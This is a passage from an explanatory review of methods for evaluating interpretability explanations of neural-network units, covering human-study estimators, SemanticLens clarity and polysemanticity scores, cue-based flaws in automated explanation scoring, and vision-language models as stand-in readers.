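$$\hat d = \frac1n\sum_{u\in S} h_u + \lambda\left(\frac1M\sum_{\text{all } u} m_u - \frac1n\sum_{u\in S} m_u\right)$$

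where $\lambda$ is a constant set from pilot data. Suppose that people find an advantage of −4 points on the sample, while the program finds −15 on the sample and −12 on all units. The sample was evidently a little harder than usual for the new method. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate rises to −2.5. The program's general dislike of the new images has no effect, because it lowers both of its averages equally.

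If $r$ is the correlation between the two advantages across units, the best choice of $\lambda$ multiplies the number of units that people must judge by $1-r^2$. The 71 units calculated earlier for a 5-point advantage would fall to about 26 if $r$ were 0.8, but only to about 65 if it were 0.3. We can't assume that $r$ is 0.8, because that figure describes accuracy with exemplars, not the difference between two methods.

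People may also be tempted to optimize for automated scores. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that this could produce networks that score very well but are still hard for people to understand. Explanation methods could have the same problem. If a developer picks the nine references that DreamSim rates as most similar to a unit's other top photographs, the score will probably rise, even if this hides the unit's second meaning.

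### Measuring how much the top images have in common

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use no query images at all. Their system collects a unit's top photographs, crops each to the part that mattered for the activation, and passes the crops through a large pretrained network such as CLIP. This turns each crop into a list of numbers, $v_i$. A unit's *clarity* is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its $n$ crops:

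$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

For *polysemanticity*, a clustering algorithm splits the crops into two groups. The system adds up the lists in each group and computes

$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos\Bigl(\sum_{i\in\text{group 1}} v_i,\ \sum_{i\in\text{group 2}} v_i\Bigr)$$

Suppose that each unit has four crops, that related crops have a similarity of 0.8, and that unrelated ones have a similarity of 0.2:

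| Crops | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Four dogs | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Two cats and two cars | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Four unrelated things | 0.20 | 0.67 |

A high polysemanticity score alone doesn't show that a unit has two clear meanings, since four unrelated things also score high. One also has to look at the clarity within each group.

The system also measures how similar two units are by comparing the averages of their crops. A layer's *redundancy* is the average similarity between each unit and its closest match. Dreyer and colleagues caution that similar-looking units may do different jobs. For example, stripes on a zebra and on a striped fish look alike, but a network that tells the two animals apart may use them very differently. Zhang and Wang's near-duplicates are the reverse case.

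Dreyer and colleagues ran a user study to compare measures of clarity, similarity and polysemanticity with human perception. Their polysemanticity measure matched human perception better than an earlier one, which measures how much clearer the examples become when split into groups.

None of these measures can show whether a new explanation beats exemplars. Nine nearly identical synthetic images would have a clarity close to 1, even if they taught people nothing about how the unit responds to photographs. But the measures could help researchers find units whose exemplars look confusing, where a new method has more room to improve on exemplars. Choosing units this way also avoids picking those on which people did poorly partly by chance. Findings from the chosen units would apply only to units of that kind, not to the network as a whole.

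### Good scores without reading the explanation

Automated scoring is more common for language models, where one model tests explanations written by another. According to Zhang and Wang, a system called Delphi made this about 150 times cheaper, partly by using simpler questions.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the way such questions are built can reveal the answers. In one common test, the scorer sees an explanation and a short passage with some tokens (words or parts of words) marked, and must say whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs of this test, covering 500 randomly chosen features of the language model GPT-2 small. The software had cut the activating passages so that the strongest activation usually fell on the middle token, which it then marked. In the other passages, the middle token was rarely marked.

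Chen also examined OpenAI's data on 400 neurons of a larger model, where the scorer predicts the activation of every token. Those files list the most activating passages first. Simple rules that ignore the explanation did better than the AI scorers in both cases:

| Rule | Rule's score | AI scorers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes if the middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Answer from the number of marks alone | 0.969 | 0.838 |
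| Predict activity in the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first two rows show balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on activating and non-activating passages. The third row shows correlations, with GPT-4 as the AI scorer.

The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead would be much less certain. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions. Chen chose the third rule after looking at the data, so its score is biased upward.

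The AI scorers showed little sign of using these cues. The middle token pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 questions per scorer, and the scorers rarely chose that answer. Their score of 0.838 may reflect real use of the explanations, but the score alone is not enough to establish this.

A better test compares each scorer with the best rule that ignores the explanation. It also tests the scorer with explanations of the wrong features. On passages cut at random positions, the best rule based on position scored 0.015. One commercial AI scorer reached 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was using the explanations.

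These results concern language models and don't show that the machine score for images has the same flaw. But the occlusion task had a similar problem, since simple rules that ignored the unit did nearly as well as people with reference images. An automated image study should therefore include a condition in which each unit gets another unit's references. This condition matters even more if researchers train the program on human answers, as Zimmermann and colleagues suggest for improving DreamSim. When Chen trained a small scorer on the stored passages without any explanations, it still reached 83% of the score it got with explanations.

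### When an AI system is the reader

A similarity measure can't use a text description, but a vision-language model can, because it accepts both pictures and text. Such a model could answer the same questions after seeing exemplars, synthetic images or a description, as a cheap pilot for the human comparison that is still missing. Zimmermann and colleagues mention such models as a possible basis for a future score. Researchers would still need to check the model against people for each kind of explanation. In the EnergyDPS pilot, one of the two AI raters scored MACO images much higher than people did.

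If the model stands in for people, it should see what they would see, including the limit of nine images. That limit makes little sense if the explanation is meant for an AI system, because a model can study thousands of photographs for every unit and people can't. Suppose that a second meaning appears in one of every 500 highly activating photographs. A random sample of nine will miss it about 98% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a random sample of 3,000. The model could also receive each photograph's activation and examples from the whole range of activations.

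For an AI reader, the natural baseline is therefore the best set of photographs it can use with the same amount of computation as the new method. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, the 2017 recipe uses as much to make nine synthetic images of one unit as it would take to run nearly 70,000 photographs through the network. A method that beats nine exemplars with human readers could easily do worse than this baseline.

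An AI reader could still learn something new from synthetic or edited images about a trigger that no photograph contains, or about two things that always appear together.

The reader must not have access to the network during the test, because it could get the answer by running the query images through it. The reader may also have learned about ImageNet photographs or well-known InceptionV1 units from its training data. Researchers should hide the network's name and the unit's number, and test the reader without references to measure how much it can answer from memory.
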